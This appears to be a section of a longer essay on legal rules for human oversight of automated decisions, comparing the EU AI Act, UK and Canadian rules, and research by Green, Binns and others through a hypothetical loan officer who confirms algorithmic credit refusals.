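The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable those people to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and "remain aware" of automation bias. For some systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border officials.

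The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people when it is used to help make decisions about them.

If the scoring software falls under the Act, the credit agency would have to tell the bank about relevant weaknesses, such as errors in matching people to addresses. The bank would have to show that Ruth has enough support. This requirement is the closest the Act comes to addressing the problem of 200 applications a day, but it sets no maximum caseload, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Neither article expressly requires anyone to test whether Ruth notices wrong scores, though a regulator could argue that the system is not being overseen "effectively"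 if she does not.

Awareness of automation bias might not help her much, since the Polish job centre clerks distrusted their software and still rarely overrode it.

Nobody yet has to comply with these duties. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a week before that date an amendment came into force that postponed them. As published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the new dates are:

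- 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, which National Law Review notes include credit assessment, employment and law enforcement;
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device;
- 2 August 2030 for providers and deployers of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities.

The legislators explained that technical standards were late and that some countries had not yet set up the authorities to enforce the rules. They also confirmed an exemption for older systems. A provider that sells even one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting these requirements until it significantly changes the design. The bank could therefore buy a scoring system in 2029 that was first sold in 2027, and neither article would protect the translator. A public agency that bought the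 same system would have to comply by August 2030.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU, and has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. The bank can no longer argue, even on a literal reading, that a click stops a decision from being solely automated, and Ruth's 997 refusals would probably count as such.

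The bank could nevertheless continue much as before. The new rules have applied since 5 February 2026. The lawyer Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes them as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. The bank would have to tell the translator about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter limits apply mainly to sensitive data, such as health records. The law now defines a human decision more clearly, but the consequences for the bank of not meeting that definition are less serious.

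The Act also lets the government specify by regulation which kinds of involvement are meaningful. A minister could use that power to require more than Ruth's click, or to declare that her click is enough.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British privacy regulator, opened a consultation on new guidance in March 2026. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that the draft requires human involvement to be active and not tokenistic. The ICO also spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026, according to the legal publisher Chambers. Many described their tools as decision support, but the legal blog Inside Privacy reports that the ICO's evidence suggested there was often no meaningful human involvement in practice.

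Thirty employers are too few to show how common this is across Britain, but the finding is a reason not to rely on an organisation's own description of its software. A regulator would learn more from Ruth's caseload and her record of approvals than from the bank's statement that a loan officer makes every decision.

### Canada's rules for federal agencies

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, introduced in 2019, binds federal agencies but not private banks. So we assume for comparison that the translator applies to a federal loan programme where Ruth works.

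The Directive covers software that assists or replaces an official's judgement, so an agency cannot avoid the rules by adding a human to the decision. Before using a system, the agency must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels based on how seriously it could affect people. Software may make the final decision at the two lower levels, but a human must make it at the two higher levels.

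This sensibly concentrates human attention on decisions that could do serious or lasting harm, but it specifies less about the quality of that attention. If the loan programme reached one of the higher levels, Ruth would formally make the final decision just by pressing the button. California's SB 1120, the law on insurance refusals, at least lists what the professional has to consider.

| Rule | Who must comply | What the rule looks for | Likely view of Ruth's refusals |
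|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | The organisation that automates the decision, or produces a score on which others draw strongly | A human with real influence over the result | Automated; lawful only under an exception |
| AI Act Articles 14 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI | Design that allows oversight; competent, trained, supported staff with authority | Ruth has authority but perhaps not enough support |
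| UK Article 22A | The organisation that makes the decision | Meaningful human involvement | Automated; usually lawful with safeguards |
| Canada's Directive | Federal agencies | A human final decision at the higher impact levels | Possibly enough in form |

### What Canada's register leaves out

In November 2025 Canada published a register of AI systems in its federal government. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) coded all 409 entries for what they disclosed about the software, the organisation and the users' discretion.

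About 86 per cent of the systems in the register are for government employees. Das and colleagues found that decisions formally remain with trained staff. For example, one entry describes a security screening tool that flags areas of concern for officers and leaves the final decision to humans. But the register rarely explains how staff learn to interpret the results, recognise a failure or combine the output with their own judgement. Some entries present a tool as a pilot whose results need checking, while others don't mention that the tool could make errors.

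The omission is most serious at the border. Fuzzy Search ranks possible matches for travellers' names and flags security risks for officers. It draws on 28 collections of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Das and colleagues found almost nothing about how officers review its flags, so a reader cannot tell whether a flag is a suggestion or automatically leads to a search. Chinook, a widely criticised tool used to process visa applications, does not appear in the register under that name.

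Few entries came with a completed impact assessment. Das and colleagues call the presence of these assessments "limited" but give no number. They cite researchers at Western University who compiled a separate register of automated tools in Canada and found published government assessments for only 4 per cent of 303 tools.

The Directive requires an assessment only for systems that help make administrative decisions about people, so neither finding proves that 96 per cent of agencies broke the rules. Many of the systems in the federal register translate documents or answer staff questions, and another 44 per cent were still in development. The register does not contain enough information to work out which systems needed an assessment, which a researcher would have to know to measure compliance. The study also covers only what agencies wrote, and the public has no way of knowing whether border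 officers review each flag carefully.

### Ben Green's argument against oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 such policies from around the world in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that all of them wrongly assume people can notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes. Some of the policies restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that a person be free to overrule the software, and some require that human input be meaningful.

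His next premise is that people often cannot. In an earlier experiment by Green and Yiling Chen, members of the public used a risk score to make predictions about criminal defendants and loan applicants. They could not reliably judge the accuracy of the score or of their own predictions, and they did not rely on the score more when it performed better. The results for bail judges also support this premise.

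Other evidence is less favourable to Green's argument. Staff in Allegheny County and the chest radiologists both rejected some of their tools' mistakes. In experiments in the Netherlands that included civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that participants were no more inclined to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. People can sometimes catch an algorithm's errors, particularly if they have information of their own. Green's argument may still hold, because lawmakers seldom check whether those conditions exist before they rely on a human.

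Green concludes that oversight rules can do harm by making a flawed tool look safe. He discusses *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a secret commercial risk score in sentencing, partly because they could disagree with the score. The Dutch justice minister gave a similar reassurance about CAS.

He also argues that the rules shift blame downwards. An agency can choose a poor tool, give Ruth two minutes per case and then hold her responsible for failing to correct the tool's errors. Requiring a human in the decision also doesn't restrict the agency's other choices, such as how Medicare pays the companies that employ reviewers in its WISeR trial.

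The conclusion that oversight rules legitimise bad tools is harder to establish than the premise about human ability. A researcher would have to show that agencies would have rejected those tools without the promise of a human check. Australia removed most of the human checks when it introduced Robodebt, so a government can adopt a bad tool without that promise.

The rules can also shift blame from employees to organisations. In the Cigna case, a promise of review by a doctor gave patients a way to challenge the company's whole procedure. In the SCHUFA case, the rule on automated decisions extended beyond the lender to the company that had calculated the score. Where blame falls depends largely on whether a court or other reviewing body uses the human-involvement requirement to question the organisation or only the employee.

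Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm for a decision, an agency should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public or its elected representatives would then review the justification and could reject it. An agency that could not meet these requirements would have to change the plan or give up the tool.

For the invented loan programme, this could mean giving officers 500 old applications, 50 of them with scores the agency knew were wrong. If officers with two minutes per case caught only 4 of the 50, the agency could not present them as a safeguard. If officers with half an hour per case caught 35, the agency would have evidence for hiring more staff. It would also need to count how many correct scores the officers overturned, because an officer who rejected every score would catch all 50 errors.

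A trial like this would be cheap compared with most software projects, though staff who know they are in a test may try harder than usual. A bigger problem is that agencies may treat the justification as paperwork. Canada already requires an assessment before use, but Das and colleagues found few in its register. Green's proposal improves on this by letting someone outside the agency say no, but those reviewers would still need enough time and expertise to judge the justification.

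### Individual review as a right to be heard

Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, offers another defence of human review in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022). He argues that it serves what he calls individual justice, the principle that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits. This defence does not depend on people being more accurate than software. Scoring the translator groups her with people who have similar records, and she can reasonably ask someone to consider whether her own circumstances make that comparison unfair.

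The legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban make a related argument for a right to contest AI decisions in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021). They draw on due process, the principle that people should have notice of a decision against them and a fair chance to challenge it. The translator's case shows why that chance can matter. Only she knows that the phone bills belong to the previous tenant, so testing at the bank would not reveal the error, but a person who listened to her could correct it.

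Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, is sceptical of a general right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he points out that human decision-makers are often opaque and biased too, and suggests people may be better served by a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. A calibrated score would make the agency's errors rarer overall, but it would not give the translator anyone to tell about the phone bills.

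Green's evidence does not refute the case for a hearing, because an official can owe someone a hearing even if hearings do not improve the average decision. This argument supports Karl's phone call, or a proper review after a refusal, but not Ruth's procedure, because the translator never speaks to Ruth and Ruth considers nothing the translator might say.

A right to be heard also works only if people use it, and few of UnitedHealth's patients appealed. Even successful appeals did not stop Robodebt. A right to individual review would help the translator, while Green's test would protect applicants who never complain. The law could require a public agency to do both, and the agency could then use the errors that reviewers found to retest the score.

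### Whether a final say makes people feel answerable

Lawmakers who require a human decision also assume that the person with the final say will feel responsible for the result and therefore check it. But having that authority may not make the person feel responsible, or feeling responsible may not lead to better checking.

Experiments on automation give reason to doubt the first. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012), Bruno Berberian and colleagues asked people to supervise a simulated aircraft while software handled varying amounts of the task. They found that participants felt less in control of what happened as the software did more, even though they still pressed the last button. The task was artificial and no real decision depended on it, but in Ruth's work, too, the software has done nearly everything before she acts.

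The second step has better support. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, reports an experiment in which students did simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who expected to account for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors caused by relying on the aid. All the students were free to disagree with the aid, but they differed in whether they expected to explain themselves, and about what.

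The same researchers and a colleague had found in 1998 that telling professional pilots they were accountable made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and they made fewer errors. The researchers looked for this correlation after the main result had failed to appear, and it may be that more careful pilots tend to feel accountable. Still, the study suggests that telling people they are accountable does not necessarily make them feel it, even when they have full authority over the controls.

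How an organisation asks for an explanation also matters. In a review of this research, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think more self-critically when they learn, before making up their minds, that they will have to explain themselves. It also helps if they do not know what the audience wants to hear, and if the audience is well informed and cares about how they reached the decision. People who learn this only after committing to a decision tend to defend it. The caseworkers in Douglas County reacted to unwelcome scores in much the same way.

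Ruth's job meets few of these conditions. She has the final say, but nobody asks her about a refusal she confirms, and she knows which button her employer expects her to press. Her manager could tell her in advance that every Friday they will discuss ten of her decisions, chosen at random and including confirmed refusals. She would also need fewer than 200 applications a day, or she would have nothing to say about most of them.
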